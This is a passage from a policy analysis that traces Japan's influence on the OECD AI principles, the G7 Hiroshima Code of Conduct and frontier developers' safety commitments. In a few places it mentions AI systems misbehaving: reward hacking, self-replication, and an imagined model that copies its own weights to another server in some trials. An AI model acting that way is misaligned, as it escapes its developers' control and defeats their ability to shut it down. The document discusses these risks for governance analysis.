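| Security: attention to security, with robustness in the explanatory comment | Systems "robust, secure and safe" throughout their lifecycle | Close match, with robustness more prominent |
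| Privacy: no infringement of the privacy of users or third parties | One of several values to respect and risks to manage | Close match in aim, no separate principle |
| Ethics: respect for human dignity and individual autonomy | Dignity and autonomy, plus the rule of law, democratic values, fairness and labour rights | Partial match, much wider |
| User assistance: support for users and opportunities for choice | People should know when they are dealing with AI | Mostly absent |
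| Accountability: efforts to be accountable to stakeholders | Accountability for proper functioning and for respecting the other principles | Same word, stronger meaning |
| No equivalent principle | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Absent from Japan's principles |

The close matches are on subjects that almost everyone writing about AI ethics covered. Japan's more distinctive ideas were less widely adopted. Collaboration between AI systems was the first principle on Japan's list and reflected MIC's interest in networks, but the OECD has no equivalent principle for developers. The idea is also absent from all 38 government guidelines in the conference's later survey.

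The Japanese draft was considerably more specific about controllability than the OECD principles. It gave advice on testing systems in advance and on stopping, disconnecting or repairing them. One example it gave of what to test for was reward hacking, in which a system achieves its goal to the letter in a way its developer did not intend. The OECD's "capacity for human determination", which comes under human-centred values and fairness, is about people keeping a say in decisions, and a company could satisfy it with an appeals desk. The 2019 text comes closest to addressing shutdown in its definition of the AI lifecycle, which includes the possibility of deciding to retire a system at any point during operation but places no obligation on the developer.

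In 2019, the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". The Japanese drafters had already recognised that a system given a human objective might still do something its developer did not want.

The OECD gave robustness more prominence than Japan had, putting it in a heading. Japan's 2016 text included robustness in the security principle itself, but the 2017 text moved it to the explanatory comment, where it meant resistance to physical attacks and accidents. When MIC's advisers reviewed the Japanese draft in 2022, they entered "No content" under robustness, although, according to a footnote, the draft included a similar concept.

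The OECD's safety principle suits frontier AI better than Japan's because it covers any foreseeable misuse, not only harm through moving parts.

### Other places the ideas could have come from

Some of the overlap between Japan's principles and the OECD's may come from earlier OECD work that Japan drew on. The 2016 handout from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications proposed starting from existing OECD guidelines on privacy and security, and the 2017 draft told developers to consult them. The shared non-binding form is also weak evidence of Japanese influence, because every OECD recommendation is non-binding.

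The European Commission's expert group is a strong rival to Japan as an influence on the OECD principles. It published draft ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in December 2018, between the second and third meetings of the OECD's experts, and two Commission officials sat in the OECD group. The Commission's draft covered robustness, safety and human oversight, and the OECD also adopted "trustworthy AI" as its organising phrase. The Japanese draft was meant to win users' trust but did not use that phrase. The Commission's experts finished their guidelines in April 2019, after the OECD committee had approved its text, so ideas could have passed in both directions. The Commission's draft also reached Japan, where the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* cited it.

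The Asilomar principles, which the US-based Future of Life Institute published in January 2017, are closer to the OECD's wording than anything in the Japanese draft. They ask that AI systems be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", while the OECD wants systems "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". This similarity does not prove that the OECD copied Asilomar, and the institute had no member in the expert group. The Japanese drafters did not name the Asilomar principles, but they cited an earlier research agenda from the same institute and took reward hacking from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Japan's account of control therefore drew on English-language safety research that other members of the OECD group could read directly.

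The managing director of the IEEE, an international association of engineers, was a member of the group. The IEEE's draft guidance on ethical design gave priority to human well-being, which is in the OECD's first principle but has no counterpart among Japan's nine principles.

Canada and France are more likely to have influenced the agenda than the text of the principles. Canada's G7 presidency produced a "common vision" for AI at Charlevoix in 2018, and that December the two countries set out plans for an international panel on AI. The OECD's council told its committee to take the panel into account in later work. The panel was a proposed institution, so it would not have supplied a clause on robustness or control.

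"Human-centric" may be the best example of a Japanese phrase that spread abroad. Japan's 2017 draft aimed at a human-centred society. Two months later, the Turin ministers adopted "human-centric" AI and referred to MIC's work, and the OECD's preamble uses the same term. This sequence suggests Japanese influence, but the phrase is too vague to guide developers and general enough that several governments could have arrived at it separately.

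### What the 2024 update added

The OECD revised its definition of AI in November 2023 and its principles on 3 May 2024, mainly in response to generative AI. The report to the OECD's council for the 2024 revision included a survey of adhering countries' views on the risks of advanced AI systems (OECD, 2024).

Under a new clause in the updated safety principle, mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate, to let people override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The OECD's explanation of the change refers to "human interaction", so a system that only corrects itself would not satisfy the clause. The revised text also replaces "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". Under the revised text, companies should also address intentional misuse.

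The OECD's revised override clause is much closer to Japan's 2017 comment than anything in the 2019 text. Both include repair, a less obvious choice than stopping the system. The OECD's new definition of AI also covers systems that can keep changing after deployment, as Japan's definition had six years earlier. Japan's text remains stronger in one respect, because it encouraged developers to test controllability before release, whereas the OECD's clause does not call for evidence that the override works.

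The resemblance is still weak evidence that the OECD took the idea from Japan. By 2022 the idea was widely available, and 11 of the 38 government guidelines in the MIC advisers' survey covered human intervention or controllability. One of the foreign texts they quoted called for people to be able to stop a system that showed unintended escalation. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines already had a requirement named "human agency and oversight". CSIS contrasts that European emphasis on overseeing machines with Japan's concern about people depending on them. The OECD does not mention Japan in its published reasons for the clause.

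### Japan in the chair

Japan did not host the meeting where the OECD made its 2019 decision, and Iida was still the incoming chair of the digital economy committee that November, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2019 OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

Japan held the G20 presidency in 2019. Trade and digital economy ministers endorsed the G20 AI Principles in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June, and the leaders welcomed them in Osaka later that month. The principles are non-binding and have the same five headings as the OECD's (Digital Watch, *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles*, 2019). Japan's presidency therefore added little to the content, but it widened support, since China and India belong to the G20 but had no members in the OECD's expert group. Their ministers' endorsement does not show that either government later applied the principles to its own developers.

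Japan also chaired the OECD ministerial meeting that adopted the 2024 update, and its communications minister led the session on AI. The committee had already drafted the changes, but chairing the meeting gave Japan a chance to promote them, along with the work on advanced AI it had begun at the G7 in Hiroshima the year before.

### Strong on the agenda, weak on the wording

Japan's strongest claim to influence is in setting the agenda. It raised AI principles at the G7 before the OECD had begun its own work on AI, as G7 ministers and OECD officials later acknowledged. This probably led the OECD to start perhaps a year or two earlier on a text it would have written eventually.

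Hosting the G20 mattered because it let Japan present a new OECD text to governments that had not helped write it. A presidency less interested in AI might have left the text for another year. Japan's contribution of people was moderate, and Nishigata's four years in the secretariat may have mattered more than the country's two seats among 55. It is unclear whether Japan also contributed much money.

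There is little evidence that Japan supplied the wording. The most distinctive Japanese principle disappeared, the safety and robustness language has closer parallels elsewhere, and the 2019 text lacked the detailed advice on control. If the committee's drafts from early 2019 showed that Japan had proposed language on stopping or repairing AI systems and other governments had removed it, the 2024 clause would look more like a delayed Japanese success. Without such a record, it is at least as likely that the OECD reached the same idea by another route, after generative AI had made the problem harder to ignore.

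## The Hiroshima Code of Conduct for advanced AI

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a round of talks on generative AI and other advanced systems, at their Hiroshima summit on 19 May 2023, under Japan's presidency. Within six months, the process led to a code of conduct for the organisations that build such systems. This makes the process the most direct way Japan could have influenced frontier developers.

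The G7's digital ministers met online on 7 September 2023 and backed four pieces of work: an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, guiding principles for everyone involved in AI, a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems, and joint projects on tools and good practice (G7, 2023). On 30 October, the G7's leaders welcomed the code and guiding principles for developers, and promised to keep both up to date (G7, 2023). The code expands the 11 principles into 11 actions. On 1 December, the ministers combined these texts with principles for all AI actors in a "Comprehensive Policy Framework" and asked developers to commit to the code (G7, 2023). *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa) calls the framework the first AI policy package that the G7's leaders agreed on.

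The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary guidance. The leaders asked organisations to follow it while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and let each jurisdiction apply it in its own way. Governments with quite different plans could therefore accept it. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) presented the code as a complement to the binding AI Act that the EU was then finishing, whereas Japan was not preparing such a law.

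### The eleven actions

Under **Action 1**, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks before they release a system and throughout its use. They should combine their own tests with independent external ones, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack or misuse a system to find its faults. They should test in secure environments and at several points, especially before release, and document the tests.

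The G7 lists seven kinds of risk for developers to consider in these tests:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- dangers to health and safety, including from systems that control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
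- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy or other laws;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation;
- a chain reaction that harms a whole city, field of activity or community.

Self-replication matters because a model that can copy itself to another computer might keep running after its developer has shut down the original. It is the closest the code comes to addressing loss of control. None of the 11 actions covers shutting a system down, overriding it or keeping it under human supervision. Japan's 2017 draft guidelines had raised all three in some form.

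The wording on these risks is weak. Developers "commit to devote attention" to them "as appropriate", so a company could test a model for help with weapons, find that it provides some, release it anyway and still meet the commitment. Under a stricter sentence in the preamble, organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Read literally, that could require a developer to abandon a release, but the G7 did not explain how large a risk must be to count as substantial.

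Under **Action 2**, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with what they find. The G7 encourages them to keep records of reported incidents and to reward outsiders who report weaknesses responsibly.

Under **Action 3**, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, describing what the system can do, its limits and which uses suit it. The report should include details of safety and security evaluations and the results of red-teaming. This is one of the easier actions to check from outside, because anyone can see whether a report has been published. The report's quality is harder to judge, because the standard is "meaningful information".

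Action 4 asks developers to "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents, among themselves and with governments, civil society and academics. The information includes evaluation reports and details of security risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get around safeguards. Developers should share it with public authorities "as appropriate", while protecting intellectual property. The G7 did not define "incident" or name an office to receive reports.

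Under action 5, developers should adopt and disclose policies for managing risk, update them regularly and train staff to follow them. The policies need not identify any capability that would make the developer stop.

**Action 6** concerns security, especially of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Under the code, developers should store weights in a suitably secure environment, limit access, review their defences regularly and have a programme to detect insider threats. These measures are concrete, but the G7 did not specify which attackers they should withstand, and a foreign intelligence service is much harder to keep out than a criminal gang.

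The remaining actions are less relevant to AGI risks. **Action 7** is to develop watermarks or other ways of identifying AI-generated content, where technically feasible. **Action 8** is to prioritise research on safety, security and social risks, and **action 9** is to build AI that helps in areas such as climate change, health and education. **Action 10** is to help develop international technical standards and use them where appropriate. **Action 11** covers the quality of training data and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

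### Who supplied the content

Much of the risk list in action 1 had appeared three months earlier in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which sets out voluntary commitments by US developers and lists risks that their testing should cover.

| Subject | White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima Code, October 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Adds nuclear risks and a reference to non-state actors |
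| Cyber | Help with finding, exploiting or using vulnerabilities | Almost identical |
| Tools | Interaction between systems, tool use and control of physical systems | Adds interference with critical infrastructure |
| Self-replication | Models that can copy themselves | Adds models that train other models |
| Society | Bias and discrimination, as examples | Adds privacy, disinformation and democratic values |
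| Chain reactions | Absent | Harm spreading through a city, field or community |
| What developers promise | To give these risks "significant attention" | To "devote attention" to them "as appropriate" |

The code's passage on cyber capabilities was almost certainly copied from the American list. The two share 27 consecutive words, including an aside that such capabilities can also be useful for defence. The G7 issued the code as guidance but kept the wording of a pledge in several places, where "organizations commit" to something as if they had already signed. The negotiators widened the American list and weakened the promise attached to it, though it is unclear which governments asked for either change.

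Actions 4 and 6 also have counterparts in the July White House commitments. Inflection AI, a US developer that had made those commitments, praised the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* for building on them and extending them beyond the United States. The company also credited Japan with using its G7 presidency to start a wide-ranging review of what developers should promise.

The EU and the United States had also announced a code of their own. On 31 May 2023, 12 days after the Hiroshima Process began, Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, promised a draft within weeks. She said it could include watermarking and external audits, according to The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023). Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, wanted the code to be open to "all like-minded countries",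 according to The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023). The two sides planned to present it to G7 leaders as a joint proposal, according to Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023).

The European Commission later traced its work on the G7 code back to that May meeting. This makes the EU a co-author by its own account, although the Commission had an interest in claiming credit. The finished code includes watermarking but not external audits, although "independent external testing measures" may be what remains of them.

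Japan's own ideas are harder to find in the code. It repeats the phrase "human-centric" and builds on the OECD AI Principles, but omits Japan's controllability principle. The item closest to that principle, on self-replication, came from the American list.

Japan contributed mainly as chair and broker. It put generative AI on the leaders' agenda and brought the G7 to an agreed text in just over five months, while the EU was finishing a binding law and the United States was relying on company promises. Without Japan's efforts, the EU and the United States would probably still have published a voluntary code, since they had already announced one. But that code might have taken longer to win the support of the other G7 members, and the OECD might not have gained a role in monitoring it. The United States is the most likely source of the passages on weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication,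 judging by the published texts.

### An imagined release

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and wants to release it in June. Its testers find that the model gives a biology graduate useful help growing a dangerous virus. When they connect the model to a cloud account, it copies its weights to a second server in 3 of 100 trials.

A developer first has to decide whether the Hiroshima Code of Conduct applies to it. The code covers "the most advanced AI systems" but sets no compute threshold or capability test. A company whose model is slightly behind the best could argue that it is outside the code, even if its model gives equally good advice about viruses.

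If the developer accepts that the code applies, it should investigate both findings in a secure environment and involve independent testers, because both are on the G7's list. The code does not specify how many testers to involve, how much access they should have or whether they may publish what they find, so one contractor with two days' access might be enough.

The developer then trains the model to refuse questions about viruses and removes its default access to cloud accounts. In a second round of tests, the copying stops and the model gives virus advice much less often, but a persistent tester can still get some. The code sets no threshold for "unreasonable" risk, the term in action 1, or "substantial" risk, the term in the preamble. The developer's managers, who want to release the model in June, must therefore decide whether the remaining risk meets either description.

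Action 3 of the code asks developers to publish a transparency report but sets no deadline. If a developer published its report after selling a model for three months, it would be hard to show that the developer had broken the code. The report should include the red-teaming results, although a sentence about having "found and addressed biological risks" might pass as a summary of them.

In July a user posts a prompt that makes the model give the virus advice again. The developer should fix the problem, and it should tell other developers and the authorities "as appropriate". The code sets no deadline for this, so the developer could tell them within an hour or after several months. In August an employee copies the weights to a personal drive. Action 6 was meant to prevent this, but now that it has happened, the developer should share information under action 4, again with no deadline.

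No public body is responsible for deciding whether a developer has complied. In 2023 G7 leaders promised to work with the OECD on monitoring tools, which led to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, a voluntary scheme in which organisations describe their own practices. The code gives careful developers a useful checklist, particularly on self-replication and insider theft, but a developer could do very little at each stage and still claim to have followed it.

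### The Friends Group and the presidencies of 2024 and 2025

Japan tried to widen support for the process after its presidency ended. In May 2024 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that endorse the spirit of the process. The group had 66 members by March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. The Friends Group has met in person twice, both times in Tokyo, and announced an action plan at the second meeting in March 2026. A separate Partners' Community, for companies and other organisations, began in February 2025 with 16 members, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have since joined. CAIDP is also a member.

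Membership has continued to grow. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the Friends Group had 69 countries and the EU by August 2026, and that the Partners' Community had 52 members by October. However, endorsing the spirit of the process requires very little of a government, and most members have no frontier developer to influence. 春夏冬 similarly argues that a larger membership does not by itself lead developers to report on what they do.

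Under Italy's G7 presidency in 2024, ministers met in Trento in March and gave the OECD the job of developing tools to monitor how organisations that voluntarily commit to the code apply it. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations from 10 countries. When the digital ministers met again in October, their agenda covered the Hiroshima Process, AI in the public sector, digital government and digital identity (G7, 2024).

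Canada's presidency in 2025 focused more on getting businesses to use AI. The leaders' AI Adoption Roadmap, agreed at Kananaskis in June, drew on the Hiroshima Process as a way to "foster trust". That December the industry and digital ministers of the G7 (2025) met in Montréal to advance "economic competitiveness and prosperity". They valued the reporting framework for its effect on users' trust and asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand. Trust can help a company sell an unsafe product as well as a safe one, so it is a poor substitute for evidence about weapons or self-replication risks.

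CAIDP had asked for much more before Kananaskis, urging the leaders to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law and to require the termination of AI systems that evade human control. The second request would have brought back something close to the shutdown advice in Japan's 2017 draft, this time as a binding duty.

### Frontier AI returns to the G7 agenda in 2026

France took over the G7 presidency in 2026. The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, and their declaration (G7, 2026) covered design flaws, cybersecurity vulnerabilities and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It did not mention loss of control, and it called for a "pro-innovation approach". The ministers praised the revised reporting framework but did not mention any revision of the code, which the leaders had promised in 2023 to keep up to date.

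*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and that the company shut them down worldwide without notice. When the G7 leaders met in Evian three days later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them for a working session for the first time.

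Bitter argues that the suspension showed the other members how much they depended on the United States. Access to American models was therefore on the agenda alongside safety, and the leaders discussed providing it through a "trusted partners" scheme, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They also agreed to share data and to seek impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models. In the G7's *Leaders statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), they responded to the rapid advance of frontier models by giving finance ministers and central bank governors a task that, according to techpartner.news, included assessing the effects on financial stability and labour markets.

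In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he was talking with foreign counterparts about an organisation to tackle AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The digital ministers discussed a more modest option when they met online on 20 October. 春夏冬 gives a detailed account of the chair's statement from that meeting, based on the Japanese communications ministry's provisional translation.

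The October statement repeats the May declaration's concern about cyberattacks and weapons, and adds unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The ministers discussed measures that developers could take to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a model's life, including before and during its deployment and placement on the market. This is almost the wording of action 1, so the G7 was still describing the problem in the code's terms three years later. But the ministers only discussed these measures, and France issued the statement as chair.

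The ministers also considered a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the four G7 channels that currently handle frontier AI, including in a serious and fast-moving case. These channels are a digital and technology working group, a working group of national cybersecurity agencies, a cyber expert group of financial authorities, and the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which reports through foreign ministries. All four would have a reason to respond if a new model suddenly made it easy to break into banks. The ministers did not decide to create the high-level group, but it remains an option. Even if they create it, it would coordinate governments and would not necessarily judge whether a developer had followed the code.

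Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, called the Hiroshima Process a common foundation for international AI governance and wanted it to respond quickly to new risks. The chair's statement lists the reporting framework among the existing work that the G7 could use, along with an international network on AI measurement, standards bodies and an OECD working group. 春夏冬 sees this as an advantage for Japan, because a new institution would have reopened the question of who leads. That is a fair reading of Japan's diplomatic position, but the advantage matters less for safety because the existing framework still relies on developers to volunteer information about themselves.

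A declaration outside the G7 has since gone further. On 9 November 2026, six governments, ten companies and several civil society groups signed the Paris Call, which names the Hiroshima Process first among the efforts that prepared the way for it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also lists "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, a word missing from the Canadian version.

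The Paris Call is also a declaration without penalties, but unlike the Hiroshima Code, it assigns the job of judging developers. The first signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Canada and France were the only G7 governments to sign at the outset. Japan's government did not, though the declaration remains open to new signatories.

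## Whether the Hiroshima Code shaped company safety commitments

Frontier AI developers made their main safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, in safety policies that individual companies began to publish that September, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The G7 issued the Hiroshima Code in October 2023, so it could have influenced only the commitments made after that.

### The White House pledges

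AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, an archived copy of the White House announcement, names seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

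The companies made eight promises. They would test models with their own staff and outside experts, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who found faults. They would also help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, report what their models could and could not do, research social risks, and build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

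The companies' pledges about particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than any already released, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, the leading models of the time. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), identified a bigger gap, which was that the companies had not explained how test results would affect the decision to release a model, or whether anyone had to brief senior managers on them beforehand. The G7's Hiroshima Code has much the same gap.

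### Safety policies around the Bletchley summit

Some developers began to fill this gap themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early example of a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it will apply. Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities and requires the company to pause if those safeguards are not ready.

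The UK government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park at the start of November, days after the G7 issued the code. Several companies published reports on their safety work before the summit. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. OpenAI adopted a safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, later that year.

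METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, first compared these policies in August 2024 and found that every one it studied used capability thresholds, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer must have particular safeguards in place.

### What companies promised in Seoul

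On 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included most of the leading US developers, Mistral AI of France, Cohere of Canada, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. None of the 16 was Japanese. Four more companies have joined since. When the UK government updated the list in February 2025, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) noted that the number of Chinese signatories had increased significantly.

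The commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, set out a sequence of steps:

1. **Assess the risks.** A company should do this throughout a model's life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It should take account of how well its safeguards work.
2. **Set thresholds.** The company should define the point at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. It should explain how it chose that point, give examples, and make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed it.
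3. **State the safeguards.** The company should describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or securing its weights.
4. **Stop if the safeguards are not enough.** The company should continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme, it should "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a developer runs a trial in which 10% of biology graduates can complete the main steps of making a dangerous virus without AI. It decides in advance that raising this figure to 30% would be intolerable. Its new model raises it to 40%. After the developer trains the model to refuse such requests, the figure falls to 15%, so the developer may release it. If persistent users could still raise the figure to 35%, and no other safeguard brought it below 30%, the developer would have promised not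 to release the model. Under the Hiroshima Code, the developer could wait for the results before deciding how much risk was too much.

However, the Seoul commitments leave several decisions to each company. The company sets the threshold at which a risk becomes intolerable, although it should seek views from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate. It also judges whether its safeguards have worked, and it may change its approach later as long as it publishes the change and the reasons.

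The companies also promised to assign staff and resources to this work and to be open about it. They may withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk, or if it is commercially sensitive and disclosure would do disproportionate harm, but they should still share more detail with trusted actors. They were to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published policies, none of them Japanese.

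### Testing the claim of Japanese influence

For the Hiroshima Code to have shaped these promises, four things need to be true:

- the code came before the promises;
- developers knew about it and used it;
- its content reappears in what they promised;
- no other source explains that content as well.

The Hiroshima Code could not have influenced the White House pledges, which came three months earlier. Instead, the G7 reused parts of the pledges in the code, after the White House promised in July 2023 to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". Anthropic's first policy also came before the final code, so the code was not a source for it, though Anthropic may have known one was coming because G7 ministers had announced it on 7 September. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Seoul commitments came after the code and could have drawn on it.

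Developers knew about the code. On the day the G7 issued it, Inflection AI reproduced all 11 actions, wrote that "we support them all" and added that a group of leading AI companies also supported the code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI later joined the Hiroshima Process's community of partners.

There is much less evidence that companies used the code to write their policies. Inflection AI endorsed the code more plainly than most companies but is not among the 12 that METR lists as having frontier safety policies, so a company can endorse the code without having a safety framework. This is only weak evidence against the code's influence, because Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, and the company then had less reason to write a policy for frontier models.

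The UK government's press release on the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (21 May 2024), describes them as building on the Bletchley agreements, the US pledges and the Hiroshima Code. This is the most direct official evidence that the Code shaped the commitments. But the press release also quotes representatives of 13 of the 16 companies, and none of them mentions Hiroshima. Meta's and Cohere's representatives referred to Bletchley. Anna Makanju of OpenAI wrote that the commitments would promote wider use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". Amazon's David Zapolsky came closest to acknowledging the G7 when he referred to a "multi-year effort to establish global norms".

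Press comments are weak evidence of how a company drafted its policy, because companies often use them to praise themselves and their hosts. Stronger evidence would be a safety framework in which a developer attributed a particular threshold or safeguard to the code. A citation alone would prove little, because a company can cite the code without changing its plans.

The Seoul commitments do not mention Hiroshima. This too is weaker evidence against the Code's influence than it looks, because the commitments also do not mention the White House pledges, which their drafters plainly relied on.

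### Which parts could have come from the code

Before setting out the four steps, the companies affirm a list of "current best practices". The list covers the same eight subjects as the White House pledges, in the same order and often in the same words. The Hiroshima Code also covers all eight, but in a different order and mixed with other subjects.

| Element of the Seoul commitments | White House pledges, July 2023 | Hiroshima Code, October 2023 | Likeliest source |
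| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of eight best practices | Same subjects in the same order | Same subjects in a different order | White House |
| AI for "the world's greatest challenges" | "Society's greatest challenges" | Same wording as Seoul | Possibly the code |
| Assessing risk throughout the model's life | Testing for major public releases | Testing at several points, especially before release | Possibly the code |
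| Publishing a policy on managing risk | Disclosure of safety procedures in reports on models | Adopt and disclose risk management policies | The code or company policies |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | Absent | Absent | Company policies |
| Not developing or deploying above a threshold | Absent | No systems that pose "substantial risks", but no threshold | Company policies |

The change from "society's" to "the world's" is slight evidence of the code's influence. The phrase is common, and someone preparing an international announcement might have made the same edit without looking at a G7 text. If the edit came from the code, it affected the least demanding promise on the list.

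Action 5 of the code, on risk management policies, is more likely to have had an influence. Unlike the White House pledges, the code included a request that companies publish a policy of this kind, and it came seven months before Seoul. An official drafting the Seoul commitments could have taken the general idea from the code and the details from companies. However, Anthropic had published a much more specific policy before the code existed, so the official could have found both the idea and the details without the code.

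The promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model also has a precedent in the code's preamble, which includes a sentence against systems that pose substantial risks. The Seoul version of the promise is far more useful because it requires a company to define in advance what it would refuse to release. Anthropic's policy is a closer match to the Seoul version than the preamble is, because it already linked a pause to missing safeguards.

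Capability thresholds have no counterpart in the code. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, an announcement at the end of the Seoul summit in May 2024, states that 27 countries agreed "for the first time" to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. This suggests that the G7 had not already agreed on any in Hiroshima.

The code might still have influenced how companies chose their thresholds. Under the Seoul commitments, a company's thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that its home government is party to. A US or Canadian company could treat the Hiroshima Code as one of these, although it is voluntary guidance and lawyers might disagree. The code offers a useful list of risks, but no level of risk to align a threshold with.

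### The best case for influence

The best argument for the code's influence rests more on who accepted the promises and where than on what they contained. In mid-2023, the White House pledges were an arrangement between the US government and a few companies. The code turned much of their content into commitments that all the G7 governments could ask of any developer. Inflection AI made this argument at the time.

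A Canadian or French minister may also find it easier to ask a domestic company to follow the G7's Hiroshima Code than a promise made to an American president. The UK helped negotiate the code and then organised the summits at Bletchley and Seoul, so its officials had an agreed international text when they asked companies for more. The code may therefore have had some influence on company commitments through officials, even if no company consulted it.

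The argument is strongest for Japanese companies. None were in the White House group or the original Seoul group, so the Hiroshima Code was their most natural international reference. A Japanese developer that wanted to show foreign customers it took safety seriously could cite a text its own government had promoted. The benefit for AGI-relevant risks is smaller, because few Japanese companies build frontier models and the code lacks the thresholds that make the Seoul commitments demanding.

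Companies outside the United States could also be reached without the code. The UK and South Korea obtained commitments from companies in China and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is a G7 member. Japan's leaders joined the Seoul summit's political declaration, but the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) opens by presenting the declaration as building on Bletchley. The annex on safety science, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), opens the same way.

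### The best case against influence

Companies and the US and UK governments can account for nearly all the substance of the commitments. The White House and the companies supplied the list of good practices, and Anthropic and OpenAI had written policies with capability thresholds before the Seoul summit. The UK and South Korea then persuaded a larger group of companies to make similar commitments. The UK government's announcement indicates this order of events, since companies were to publish frameworks "where they have not done so already".

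The White House pledges, Anthropic's policy and the Bletchley summit would probably all have come about without the Hiroshima Code. Officials could have written almost all of the Seoul commitments from those materials, perhaps with "society's greatest challenges" in place of "the world's". Removing the White House pledges would have made a much larger difference, because the Seoul list of best practices and much of the code itself would have needed another source.

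On the public evidence, the code probably gave the later commitments some extra legitimacy but had very little effect on what frontier developers promised to do about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The case for influence would be stronger if early drafts from British or Korean officials referred to action 5, or if negotiators persuaded a reluctant company by pointing out that its government had already endorsed the code.

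Japan's share of that effect is smaller still, since it brokered the code but supplied little of its content.

### Proposed limits on capability in late 2026

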